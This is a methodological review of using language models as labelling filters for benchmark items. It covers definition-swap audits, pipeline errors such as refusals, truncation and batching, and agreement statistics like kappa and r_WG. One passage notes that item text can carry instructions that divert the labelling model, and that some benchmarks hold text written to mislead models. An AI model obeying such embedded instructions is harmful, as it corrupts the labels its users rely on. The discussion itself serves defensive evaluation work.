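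The model didn't simply ignore the swapped definitions, though. Halterman and Keith found that with the ordinary codebook, the same model labelled 63% of the protest reports and 49% of the Pakistani reports correctly. If the definitions had no effect, about as many texts would have kept their original labels after the swap. The share for the protest reports was close, at 56%. For the Pakistani reports it fell to 21%, and most of the labels matched neither the old scheme nor the new one, so the swap disrupted the labelling without making the model follow the new definitions.

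Some of the confusion was in the prompt itself. Entries in the Pakistani codebook mention their own names. One example explains why the murder of an imam is an ASSASSINATION. Mishra and colleagues replaced only the name attached to each entry, so this explanation would have appeared under another category's name. A model that answered ASSASSINATION could have been following the text it was given. In a similar swap by He and colleagues, F1 against the new names was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every type of prompt. They acknowledge the same flaw, and their instructions also still used some of the old names. Both sets of figures therefore probably overstate how much the models relied on meanings learned in training.

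### Training can raise accuracy and leave the definitions unused

Halterman and Keith got their large gains in accuracy by training models on thousands of human labels. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human labels from the same three collections and repeated the audit. Accuracy with the ordinary codebook improved in all six combinations of model and collection. After the swap, the share of texts that kept the original label also rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The share that followed the new definition fell for both models on the protest reports and rose reliably in only one combination, by 2 points. This is expected, because each kind of text always came with the same name in the training data, so a model could learn the pairing without using the definitions.

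Other training can have a different effect. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) compared ordinary instruction training with a method meant to make models use definitions, on tasks that neither model had been trained on. With the normal definitions, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.772 and 0.766. The difference between them showed only when the definitions were swapped among the names, which lowered the score to 0.165 with ordinary training and to 0.522 with the other method.

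### Examples pull harder than definitions

A researcher with thousands of labelled texts can also put the ones most similar to each new text in the prompt as examples. Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.774 on the Pakistani reports with 20 such examples, and from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos with eight. It rose little on the protest reports. Randomly chosen examples did worse than similar ones in every comparison, though they still raised F1 on the Pakistani reports to 0.635.

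Mishra and colleagues then removed the language model and gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples. This method, called nearest-neighbour voting, uses no definitions. It scored 0.760 on the Pakistani reports and 0.515 on the manifestos, recovering between 74% and 93% of the gain across the two collections. The language model added most where the retrieved labels were split.

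So most of the improvement came from copying the labels of similar texts. Some of it came from using examples from the same source, since Mistral-7B's score on the manifestos fell from 0.551 to 0.483 when the examples could not come from the manifesto being labelled. A filter for benchmark items would have the same problem, because the questions most similar to a given question will often be from the same benchmark. If people labelled those questions under an older definition, the filter may keep applying that definition.

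Mishra and colleagues tested how strongly examples influence the model by swapping two labels on the examples, such as ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM, without changing the texts. The table shows how many of the model's labels within that pair switched to the other label.

| | Party manifestos | US protests | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, examples only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, examples and original codebook | 26% | 44% | 65% |
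| Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, examples and original codebook | 9% | 20% | 79% |

The codebook protected the larger model well on two collections but barely on the third. Names, definitions and examples therefore have no fixed order of strength, although definitions on their own were usually weaker.

Models followed the written definitions much better when the examples matched them. When every definition had a new name but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B scored between 0.02 and 0.03 against the new names. With the examples relabelled to match, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. A model can evidently learn to use familiar words in unfamiliar ways, but it needs examples of the new usage. A change to a filter's definition is therefore incomplete until the examples have new labels too.

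### Are swapped labels a fair test?

In a test by He and colleagues, the codebook gave the definition of a threat under the label AID. They report that a model still labelled North Korea's threat to shell a Christmas tree as THREATEN. The swapped label looks like a mistake, and many people would also choose THREATEN or ask whether someone had mixed up the labels. The researchers did not give the swapped codebook to human coders, so there is no human score for comparison. Swapping labels also leaves the boundaries between categories unchanged, so it does not test whether the model will respect a boundary in an unusual place, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

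Generic names avoid the apparent mistake. The four models in He and colleagues' study scored 0.52 with generic names and the fullest codebook, compared with an accuracy of 0.62 under the ordinary names, though the two measures differ slightly. With step-by-step reasoning, they scored 0.63 with generic names and 0.64 with ordinary ones. When the models had labelled examples but no definitions, switching to generic names lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.15. Small models can thus label by definition fairly well when the categories have no familiar names, a much more favourable result than the one from swapping.

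Removing a rule is an even more natural test, because real rubrics change that way. *LPG* (2026) studied guardrails, which are models that check text against a list of policies. It took texts that violated a policy and deleted only that policy from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this job, changed its verdict in only 36%. This fits the finding that training on a task can make a model less responsive to the written rules.

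In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label online comments for toxicity or hate speech, first under the dataset's own definition and then under realistic definitions from elsewhere. Under narrow definitions, which require an attack on a group, the share of comments that the models labelled toxic or hateful fell by 7 to 12 percentage points. Under broad definitions, it rose by 9 to 13 points. Both changes were in the right direction, so the models did respond to the text of the definition.

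However, the definitions had a limited effect. Average accuracy was 80.3% with no definition, 82.0% with the right one and 80.0% with the wrong ones. Of the errors that the models made without a definition, only 34.8% disappeared when the prompt included definitions, examples or both. One of the wrong definitions did slightly better than the right one. Casanova and colleagues offer two explanations, but their data don't show which is right. The models' prior idea of toxicity may outweigh the written definition, or the human labels may fit some other definition better than the dataset's official one. If the second explanation is right, some of the models' apparent errors come from applying the definition correctly.

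These results show that definitions affect the labels models assign, so the claim that models ignore them is too strong. But the effect is often smaller than the researcher intended, and it is smallest when a familiar category name or an old example conflicts with the definition.

### Do larger models follow definitions better?

The evidence is mixed. Mishra and colleagues ran a smaller version of their audit on Llama-3.3-70B, with one rearrangement and 200 texts per collection. The model followed the new definition for 24.5% of both the protest reports and the Pakistani reports, and for none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label for 57%, 45% and 49.5% respectively. On the first two collections, it followed the codebook more often than Mistral-7B did, but still did not follow it for most texts.

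Swapping only two names lowered the larger model's score much less than the smaller model's. Without examples in the prompt, swapping ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM cut Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistani reports from 0.548 to 0.245, but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 0.704 to 0.562. About half of the reports belong to those two categories, so a model that ignored the swap would have lost roughly half its score.

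Other studies find no consistent benefit from model size. In Casanova and colleagues' tests, Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, corrected 44% of its initial errors when given better prompts, while Qwen-2.5, with 72 billion, corrected 28%. DeepSeek-V3, the largest at 671 billion, corrected 38%. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the rating scales used for grading, so that a low number meant a good answer. The reversal affected every grader to some degree, and the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of five benchmarks.

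Findings also differ on whether models can learn from examples with flipped labels, such as positive reviews marked negative. According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), earlier research found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt the flipped meaning and smaller ones could not. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks.

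DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B both date from late 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are much more capable. The newer models are very likely better at following definitions, especially since reasoning helped the small models in several of these tests. But size alone has not reliably predicted how well a model follows a definition so far, and a researcher can check a particular model in an afternoon.

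### Categories with a technical meaning

This matters most when a category's technical meaning differs from the everyday one. A researcher might use "autonomy" for questions that test whether an AI system can carry out a long task without supervision. In medical ethics, the word refers to a patient's right to decide, and public benchmarks contain many questions about that. Likewise, "deception" might mean that an AI system misleads its own user, but the everyday word also covers phishing emails, bluffing at poker and unreliable narrators. A filter that applies the everyday meaning will include all of these, and each wrong label will look reasonable to someone who reads only the label name.

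Vague definitions make a model more likely to apply its own idea of the category. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, point out that a language model will return plausible labels for a concept such as "protest" even when the concept is left undefined.

Researchers can't detect the problem from the model's confidence scores either. Casanova and colleagues had the models state their confidence with each label, and the average was between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong. A better check is to ask the model what the category means before showing it the rubric. Casanova and colleagues did this for toxicity and measured how similar each model's explanation was to the dataset's definition. On a given dataset, the models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41 over 54 model-dataset pairs). If the model explains "autonomy"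 as a patient's right to decide and the rubric defines it differently, the researcher knows to check the items that the two definitions would label differently.

The simplest remedy is to rename the category. The everyday meaning of "Works_unsupervised" is close to the intended one, so the name no longer conflicts with the definition. A meaningless name such as "K1" also avoids the conflict, but it removes any help the name gave, and He and colleagues' scores suggest that this can reduce accuracy somewhat. The gold set and the examples should include items that would be labelled differently under the original name's everyday meaning and the written definition, such as a question about patient consent with the label "no".

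### A label-swap test for "cyber"

The filter for attack questions has only one category, so there is nothing to swap it with. For the test, the researcher can turn part of the exclusion list into a second category, "defence", defined as questions that require knowing how to recognise, prevent or repair an attack. Everything else is "neither". The prompt then exists in three versions, with these correct answers:

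| Question | Ordinary names | Generic names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input makes this login form reveal its database? | cyber | K1 | defence |
| Which command lists the services that a remote computer offers? | cyber | K1 | defence |
| Which change to this login page would stop an attacker? | defence | K2 | cyber |
| How long does it take to try every four-digit PIN? | neither | neither | neither |

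Twenty questions of each kind are enough to reveal a serious problem. They should come from the tuning items, so that the test set stays unused. The researcher may need to write some of the attack questions, since the whole collection has only 100. The swap has to change every mention of a name, including those in the exclusions, the labelled examples and the output instructions. Otherwise the test will have the same flaw as the published ones.

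Suppose the filter labels 36 of the 40 attack and defence questions correctly under the ordinary names. The researcher keeps only those 36, so that questions the filter already gets wrong don't affect the result. Under generic names, the filter still labels 33 correctly. Under swapped names, it follows the definitions for 10, keeps the old label for 22 and labels 4 "neither". This filter can use the definitions, but a familiar name often overrides them, so the researcher should try a name such as "attack_step". If accuracy had already dropped sharply under generic names, a new name would not help, and the researcher would need to improve the definitions or use a stronger model.

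A poor result under swapped names alone is weaker evidence, because the model may have treated the swap as an error. The researcher can add a sentence saying that the names are deliberate and run the test again.

The test should also include a change to the definition that somebody might really want. For instance, if commands that list a computer's services move from the "include" list to the "exclude" list, along with the example that mentions one, the model should relabel questions about those commands "not cyber" and keep its other labels the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies this principle to image filters by showing a model the same image under two policies that require different verdicts, and it gives credit only if both verdicts are right. Under that scoring, a model that labels a service-listing command "cyber" under both definitions would get one of the two answers right and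 receive no credit.

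## Which errors come from the pipeline around the model?

Even when a filter applies its definition correctly, labels can be wrong or missing because of how the researcher's program sends items to the model and reads its replies. These errors are often easier to fix than misjudgements, but they are easy to miss because the file of labels usually still looks complete.

### Answering the item instead of labelling it

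A benchmark item is itself a prompt, and it often includes instructions to the model answering it, such as to reply with a single letter. The filter's model receives the rubric and the item as one stream of text, and it may follow the item instead of the rubric. The hardest case, which is also the usual one for a filter that labels benchmark items, is when the data is itself an instruction and the wording doesn't show which instruction to carry out. *ASIDE* (2025) examines this case and proposes a way to separate instructions from data inside a model.

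Few studies measure how often filters answer an item instead of labelling it. Most instances are obvious, since a paragraph about firewalls isn't a valid label, but the program that reads the output can miss answers that look like labels. If the labels are "yes" and "no" and the item is a yes-no question, the program can't tell an answer from a label. An arithmetic item whose answer is 3 causes the same problem on a scale from 0 to 5.

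A researcher can test whether the model answers items instead of labelling them by using about 20 questions whose answers would be the wrong label, such as yes-no geography questions with the answer "yes". The mistake is easier to spot if the label names, such as "attack_step", could not be the answer to any item. Putting clear markers around the item, repeating the task after it, and including the answer key also help, the last because it leaves the model less to solve. These precautions may fail on benchmarks that test whether models resist misleading instructions, because their items contain text written to divert a model, so people should check a larger share of those labels.

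### Refusals and missing labels

A model may decline to label a dangerous item, or the provider's content filter may block the request. Zhou and colleagues lost 171 items (0.9%), partly because of such a filter. The rate can be higher when all the material is sensitive. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade 800 responses to harmful requests in English and Somali, and Claude's safety layer declined to grade 34 of them (4.25%). Dahir graded those by hand and recorded that they were human-graded. Claude had declined to grade 6% of the responses that complied with the request or were unclear, but only 3% of those in which the tested model had refused.

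Refusals can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found that their grading model refused to grade two of the six safety items in a Portuguese benchmark, whatever answer it was given. This cut the safety category to four items, and they had to correct eight earlier reports. The provider returns a refusal as a normal response, with the reason in a separate field, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it.

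Some programs replace a missing label with a default. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used a model to classify refusals and counted its empty outputs, 4% of 4,065, as "other". If the "cyber" filter defaulted to "not cyber", every attack question that the model refused to label would get a wrong label. An "unclear" label can also hide failures. *RefusalBench* (2026) used three models to judge responses to biology prompts, and one of them returned "non_responsive" for 58.1% of 2,298 responses, compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the others. The affected responses contained long technical answers, so the judge had failed to label them correctly.

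Losing even a few labels can badly distort a count. Suppose the filter makes no mistakes on the items it labels but returns nothing for 90 of the 10,000 questions, the same 0.9% as in ADeLe. If refusals concentrate on dangerous content, 40 of those 90 might be attack questions, which the count would miss.

| | Attack questions | Other questions | Total | Share testing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
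| All items | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1.00% |
| Items without a label | 40 | 50 | 90 | 44.4% |
| Items with a label | 60 | 9,850 | 9,910 | 0.61% |

A researcher who drops the unlabelled items loses less than 1% of the collection but 40% of the category. Scaling the count up to the full collection barely helps, since 0.61% of 10,000 is 61. In general, if a share *p* of items belongs to the category, and labels are missing for a share *a* of those items and a share *b* of the rest, the share among the labelled items is

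*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)].

This equals *p* only when *a* = *b*, which is unlikely if the category is about danger. Without more information, the researcher knows only that the collection has between 60 and 150 attack questions. The researcher can find the exact number by reading the 90 unlabelled items.

The program should record refusals, technical failures and "unclear" labels separately, and count each by source benchmark. If there are too many refused items for people to read, a second model can label them first. An open model run on the researcher's own computer avoids the provider's content filter, though it may also refuse. The second model's labels need a separate check against human labels, because it may include different items in the category than the first model does.

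### Invalid labels and forced formats

A model can also return two labels or invent one, and the program may then record a wrong label instead of reporting an error. Halterman and Keith read a sample of Mistral-7B's outputs and found that 45% of 62 outputs broke the rules when the model used the manifesto codebook, which has 142 categories. Only 2% of 50 outputs did so with eight categories, and none of 24 did with 12.

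Newer models produce invalid outputs much less often, but a low overall rate can still mean serious losses in one category. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on 18 labelling tasks with about 8,000 items, and only 34 outputs were invalid. Of those, 24 came from one task on implicit hate speech, and eight came from the 113 items of a task with 114 options.

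The usual remedy is *constrained decoding*. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the software blocks every token that would break the required format. Suppose a model gives "cyber" a probability of 60%, "not cyber" 20%, and all other text 20%. With the other text blocked, the two labels get 75% and 25%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Constrained Decoding* (2026). At each step towards the correct answer, the permitted tokens have some total probability. If *Z* is the product of these totals, blocking changes the chance of the correct answer from *P* to *P*/*Z*. Since *Z* is at most 1, the chance cannot fall. The proof assumes that the preceding reasoning stays the same and that the format permits the correct answer. The second assumption fails if the format permits only "cyber" and "not cyber" but the correct answer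 is "unclear".

Providers do not always enforce the required format. When Ibrahim and Zaki required Gemini to choose from a fixed list, 16 invalid outputs remained because the provider sometimes fell back to unconstrained text. The program therefore still has to check every label. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested decision models, a new type of model that scores a list of options instead of writing text. These returned no invalid answers in 23,703 calls, but the commercial one, Jev, did worse than the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 F1 points on a 100-point scale.

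A label in a valid format can still be wrong, and *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) distinguishes validity from correctness in its scoring. Forcing a format can even hide a problem, because a model that would have written "the diagram is missing" has to pick a category instead, and the output doesn't show that it guessed.

The required output format may also affect the model's judgement. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open models to solve maths, science and logic problems in formats such as JSON, a standard way of writing named fields. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points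 on maths when the software enforced XML, another data format.

Nguyen and colleagues agree that most of the accuracy loss comes from the prompt, but they dispute that enforcing the format lowers accuracy further. In their tests of open models with the same prompt and format, accuracy was as high or higher with enforcement, and ruling out impossible answers raised it by up to 17.4%. Both studies used problems that need several steps of reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling.

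On Ibrahim and Zaki's labelling tasks, a fixed list of options made little difference for a strong model, Gemini, whose median F1 rose from 0.669 to 0.676. The largest gain, 11.4 points, was on the task with 114 options. Small models are more sensitive to the answer format. In Langner and colleagues' comparison, the untrained one-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 0.250 when it gave one JSON answer and 0.363 when it answered separate yes-no questions.

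*Lost in Space* (2025) found that annotation results can differ substantially between output formats that look the same to people. For example, a format that forbids a leading space or line break may prevent the model from writing as it normally does. The researcher can run the tuning items in two formats and read the items whose labels change. It is safest to let the model reason in ordinary text before it gives the label. If everything has to be in JSON, the reasoning field should come first, although the example in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* starts with the score.

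### Items that share a prompt

Labelling many items in one prompt saves money because the program sends the rubric only once. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* tested batches of 1 to 1,000 tweets on eight models. For six of them, batches of 100 lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points at the largest sizes and produced many unreadable outputs. One of them sometimes refused large batches as outside its intended use.

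Older models give mixed results when several items share a prompt. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In more than half of the set-ups, a larger batch was more accurate than one text per prompt, but accuracy fell significantly at 1,000 texts. *BatchGEMBA* (2025) used models to score translations, and every model did worse when items shared a prompt. With 16 items per prompt, GPT-4o's scoring quality was only 2% of its level with one.

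Average accuracy doesn't show whether items in a batch influence each other's labels. In the tweet study, several models became more accurate at sorting tweets by topic as batches grew, possibly because the other tweets showed them the mix of topics. This suggests that a tweet's label can depend on the other tweets in its batch. Similarly, a question about a network command might look like an attack question in a batch of history questions, but like routine administration in a batch about breaking into servers. If the 10,000 questions are still in their original order, each one will have neighbours from its own benchmark.

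Labels can also end up on the wrong items. In the tweet study, the model had to return a plain list of labels in the order of the tweets. If a model skips one item, every later label moves up one place. *PromptPack* (2026), which describes a system for tagging advertisements, warns that models mix up items in a batch and invent tags. Its prompt requires a separate record for each item, with the item's identifier, so a program can check that every identifier appears exactly once.

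A researcher can measure how much the other items in a batch affect a label by putting a few hundred items into new random batches and counting how many labels change. Some labels change between runs anyway, so rerunning the original batches unchanged gives the baseline. Labelling one item per prompt is the safer default for benchmark questions, which are often much longer than tweets. Reusing the computation for the shared rubric avoids some of the extra computation this requires.

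### Missing text and images

Every model has a maximum input length, and some software cuts off longer prompts without a warning. The rubric alone can exceed this limit. Halterman and Keith's manifesto codebook is about 5,100 tokens long, but OLMo-7B, one of the models they considered, accepts only 4,096. In many benchmark items, the question follows a long document or program, so cutting the end removes the question.

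Output limits can also cause missing labels. Zhou and colleagues allowed 1,000 tokens for the reasoning followed by the score, so a longer explanation would have cut off the score. In a first run by Ibrahim and Zaki, two models returned many empty outputs because their hidden reasoning had used up the token limit. Menezes and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens had cut off up to 32% of the responses they wanted to compare, and regenerated them all with a limit of 1,024. Labels are probably missing more often for items that need longer reasoning, which biases counts in the same way as refusals. Counting tokens before each call catches oversized inputs, and most providers report when an output stopped because it reached the limit.

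Missing images and attachments are even harder to notice, because a text-only program leaves them out. The question "Which weakness does the attached program contain?" still reads as complete without the attachment, and a filter may label it from the word "weakness". In Halterman and Keith's manual check, four of 136 outputs had problems due to badly collected documents or missing context. A program can search for image fields, file names and words such as "figure" or "attached". The researcher can then use a model that accepts images and files, or mark the item "unclear" and record why.

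### Clues from the benchmark's name

The researcher's file usually records which benchmark each item came from, and sometimes a subject tag. If the prompt includes these, the model may label a question "cyber" because it comes from a security benchmark, regardless of what the question requires. The closest evidence is that Mistral-7B apparently relied on the word "rally" in a news report. This shortcut is especially harmful when the labels are meant to show what benchmarks contain, because they will partly repeat the benchmarks' own descriptions. Zhou and colleagues' prompt template avoids the problem by including only the rubric and the item.

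Changing the tag shows whether it affects the filter's labels. Suppose the filter labels 5 of 50 defence questions "cyber" without a tag, and 20 when the prompt includes the name of a benchmark about attacks. The name has then added 15 wrong labels. A false tag, such as a security benchmark's name on geography questions, is a more severe test. The people who label the gold set should not see the tags either. Otherwise they may rely on the tags as the filter does, and their wrong labels will match the filter's.

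Deleting the tag may not be enough, because benchmark names also appear in file paths, headings and item numbers. Occasionally an item needs its context, for instance when it asks what "this command" does and only the benchmark's introduction names the program. The researcher can then add the program's name to the item and still leave out the benchmark's name.

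## How is agreement with human labels measured, and how high is it?

A filter can run without technical failure and still put items in the wrong category. Researchers usually check for this by comparing its labels with the gold set and reporting how well the two agree. The result depends heavily on how agreement is measured, since the same labels can score 0.98 on one measure and 0.49 on another.

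### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Raw agreement on a rare category is almost automatically high, because most items obviously don't belong to it. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 benchmark questions. Each marks 20 as "cyber", and 10 of those are the same questions.

| | Second person: "cyber" | Second person: "not cyber" | Total |
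|---|---|---|---|
| First person: "cyber" | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First person: "not cyber" | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two labellers agree on 980 of 1,000 questions, or 98%, but each left unmarked half of the questions the other marked. If each had marked 20 questions at random, they would have agreed on about 96%.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, defines it as

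κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is the observed raw agreement and *e* is the agreement that would result if both people labelled at random but kept their own totals. In the example, both would say "cyber" by chance on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of questions and "not cyber" on 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, so *e* is 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49. If each person had marked half of the questions as "cyber", *e* would be 0.5, and the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

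Many papers describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch, who proposed these bands in 1977, called them arbitrary. The bands also don't adjust for how common the category is, so 98% agreement can count as moderate for a rare category and almost perfect for one that covers half the items.

Some researchers prefer coefficients by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which estimate chance agreement differently. For a yes-no label, his AC1 uses *e* = 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items marked "yes". In the example, *e* is only 0.04 and AC1 is 0.98. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) chose AC2, the version for ordered levels, because it is more robust than kappa when some categories are much more common than others. AC1 is also more stable, but in the example it is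 no more informative than raw agreement, and it hides the fact that the two people disagree about half of what they marked. It is safest to publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

### Several labellers, and levels instead of categories

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more labellers. For each item, it uses the share of labeller pairs that agree. If two people say "cyber" and a third says "not cyber", one pair out of three agrees. The average of these shares over all items is the observed agreement, which the formula then corrects for chance as before.

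*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher decides how serious each kind of disagreement is, so a rating of 1 against 5 can count for more than 1 against 2. Alpha can also be calculated when labels are missing, which is useful when nobody labels every item. For two people and ordered levels, weighted kappa also counts near misses as partial agreement.

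The *r*_WG index measures how close together the ratings of a single item are, compared with ratings picked at random. For one item,

*r*_WG = 1 − *s*² / σ²,

where *s*² is the variance of the ratings that the item received and σ² is the variance of random ratings. If all *A* levels are equally likely, σ² is (*A*² − 1)/12. The researcher then averages the index over the items.

| Measure | When it fits |
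|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two labellers, unordered categories, no missing labels |
| Weighted kappa | Two labellers, ordered levels, no missing labels |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more labellers, unordered categories, the same number of labels for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of labellers, any kind of label, some labels missing |
| *r*_WG | Several ratings per item on a numerical scale, where closeness matters more than exact matches |

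### How close ADeLe's ratings are

Zhou and colleagues used *r*_WG to check GPT-4o's ADeLe ratings. For each of the 18 scales, they drew 50 items at random, with at least three at every level, for a total of 900 rating tasks. Five of the paper's authors did the rating, with three rating each task. In a consensus ("Delphi") meeting, they then discussed every item on which their ratings differed by two or more levels. A majority vote decided the rest. Average *r*_WG was 0.83 among the human raters before the meeting and 0.86 between the consensus ratings and GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues say values above 0.7 are generally regarded as good.

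These numbers look less impressive once we work out what they mean on six levels. Random ratings have a variance of (36 − 1)/12, or about 2.92. If two raters give an item a 2 and a 3, the sample variance is 0.5, and *r*_WG is 1 − 0.5/2.92 = 0.83. So two raters who were one level apart on every item, and never once agreed exactly, would score 0.83. (The paper doesn't specify the variance formula. The sample variance is the usual choice, and the other common formula, which divides by the number of ratings, would give 0.91.)

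The people's average of 0.83 therefore means that they typically differed by about one level. GPT-4o would score 0.86 if it matched the consensus exactly on 18% of items and was one level off on the rest, or if it matched on 80% and was two levels off on the other 20%. We can't tell from the average which is closer to the truth, and a table of exact matches would have been more useful. The index is also inflated when most items fall on a few levels, because it calculates chance agreement as if all six were equally common. Two raters who picked at random among levels 1, 2 and 3 would average 0.77.

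The difference between 0.86 and 0.83 also does not show that GPT-4o rates better than a person. The 0.86 is the model's agreement with a consensus, in which individual slips have mostly cancelled out, while the 0.83 is the agreement between individuals. A fair comparison would measure one person's agreement with a consensus of the others.

Errors of one level probably do little harm to a profile that averages over thousands of items. But they would cause a researcher who keeps only items at level 3 or above to wrongly include or exclude many items near the boundary.

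The study is still one of the more careful ones in this field. Rating 50 items on one scale usually took a person 30 to 60 minutes, so the whole exercise took roughly 27 to 54 hours before the meeting. Agreement among people was lowest on the scale for knowledge of social sciences and humanities (0.70), while GPT-4o's agreement was lowest on the scale for applied sciences (0.75).

### How high agreement is for categories

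The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests how AI agents trade rewards against ethical behaviour in 134 text-based games, used GPT-4 to label its scenes, and its 2023 paper reported that the model did better than human annotators. But a model looks better when the human labels it is compared with are poor. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a carefully run group of 415 crowd workers on 3,177 pieces of text from scientific papers. GPT-4 labelled 83.6% correctly, and the workers 81.5% at best. Combining both sets of labels raised accuracy to as much as 87.5%, so the model and the workers must have made partly different mistakes.

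Agreement is highest when the rubric leaves little to judge. For *CODE2BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built programming tasks from functions in public software projects and used GPT-4o to remove unsuitable functions. Much of their rubric is concrete, such as whether a function takes only basic types of input or writes to a file. On 50 functions, GPT-4o reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 with the consensus of two experienced programmers. On 100 functions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 with one another.

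A kappa of 0.95 on 50 functions means there was only one disagreement, since two would have lowered it to 0.92 or less. With one in 50, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as one in ten. The result is good evidence that the filter is at least fairly good, but it doesn't show that it is excellent.

Agreement is much lower on vaguer categories. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) sorts sentences from AI models' written reasoning by what each one does, such as applying a known formula. The researchers checked all of their language-model judges against 400 human annotations in total. For the judges that assessed these categories, agreement with people (kappa for labels, correlation for scores) was between 0.45 and 0.52. On well-defined categories, kappa was 0.80. This fits the idea that the definition matters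 more than the model, but the comparison could be partly circular, because agreement on the well-defined categories had to be higher if the researchers recognised the ambiguous ones by the disagreement about them.

The problem persists with newer models. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label exam questions by subject and found that 85.1% of 3,044 labels matched the reference categories. The paper attributes the mismatches to unclear categories (law can belong to the humanities or the social sciences), catch-all categories and subjects with very few questions. The reference came from assigning whole subjects to categories, so some mismatches may be questions that don't fit their assigned subject. BenchHub's labels suggested that such questions are common.

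*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) had three of its authors label 127 benchmark questions that AI models had apparently got wrong. They decided whether the model had made a genuine error, the question was faulty or ambiguous, or the answer was merely in the wrong format. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.65. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the three on 88.2% of questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.3%.

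We can learn little from those percentages, because the majority called 107 of the 127 questions genuine errors. Giving every question that label without reading it would have produced 84.3% agreement. The paper reports that people called 15.7% of questions faulty or ambiguous, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude, and concludes that people apply a looser standard. But to reach 88.2% agreement, GPT-5.4 must have matched people on at least five of the 20 questions they considered faulty, which is already 3.9% of 127. The 2.6% must therefore refer to a different set of questions. The human sample also deliberately included extra questions that a model had flagged, so the comparison doesn't show that people were stricter or looser than the models.

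### People's agreement with each other as a yardstick

Since people also disagree with each other, many researchers test whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* used this test to choose its model judges. Two people and five models each rated 11 sets of categories for software research on 12 criteria. Agreement between the two people, measured by AC2, was 0.588. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with people about as well, but a Llama and a Mistral model agreed with them much less, so the researchers dropped those two.

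The test is a reasonable way to spot unsuitable models, but it is easier to pass than it sounds. For example, in *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), two people judged whether categories and their subcategories were at sensible levels of detail. They agreed with each other on 66% of items (kappa 0.35), while GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 74% and with the other on 72% (kappa 0.46 with each).

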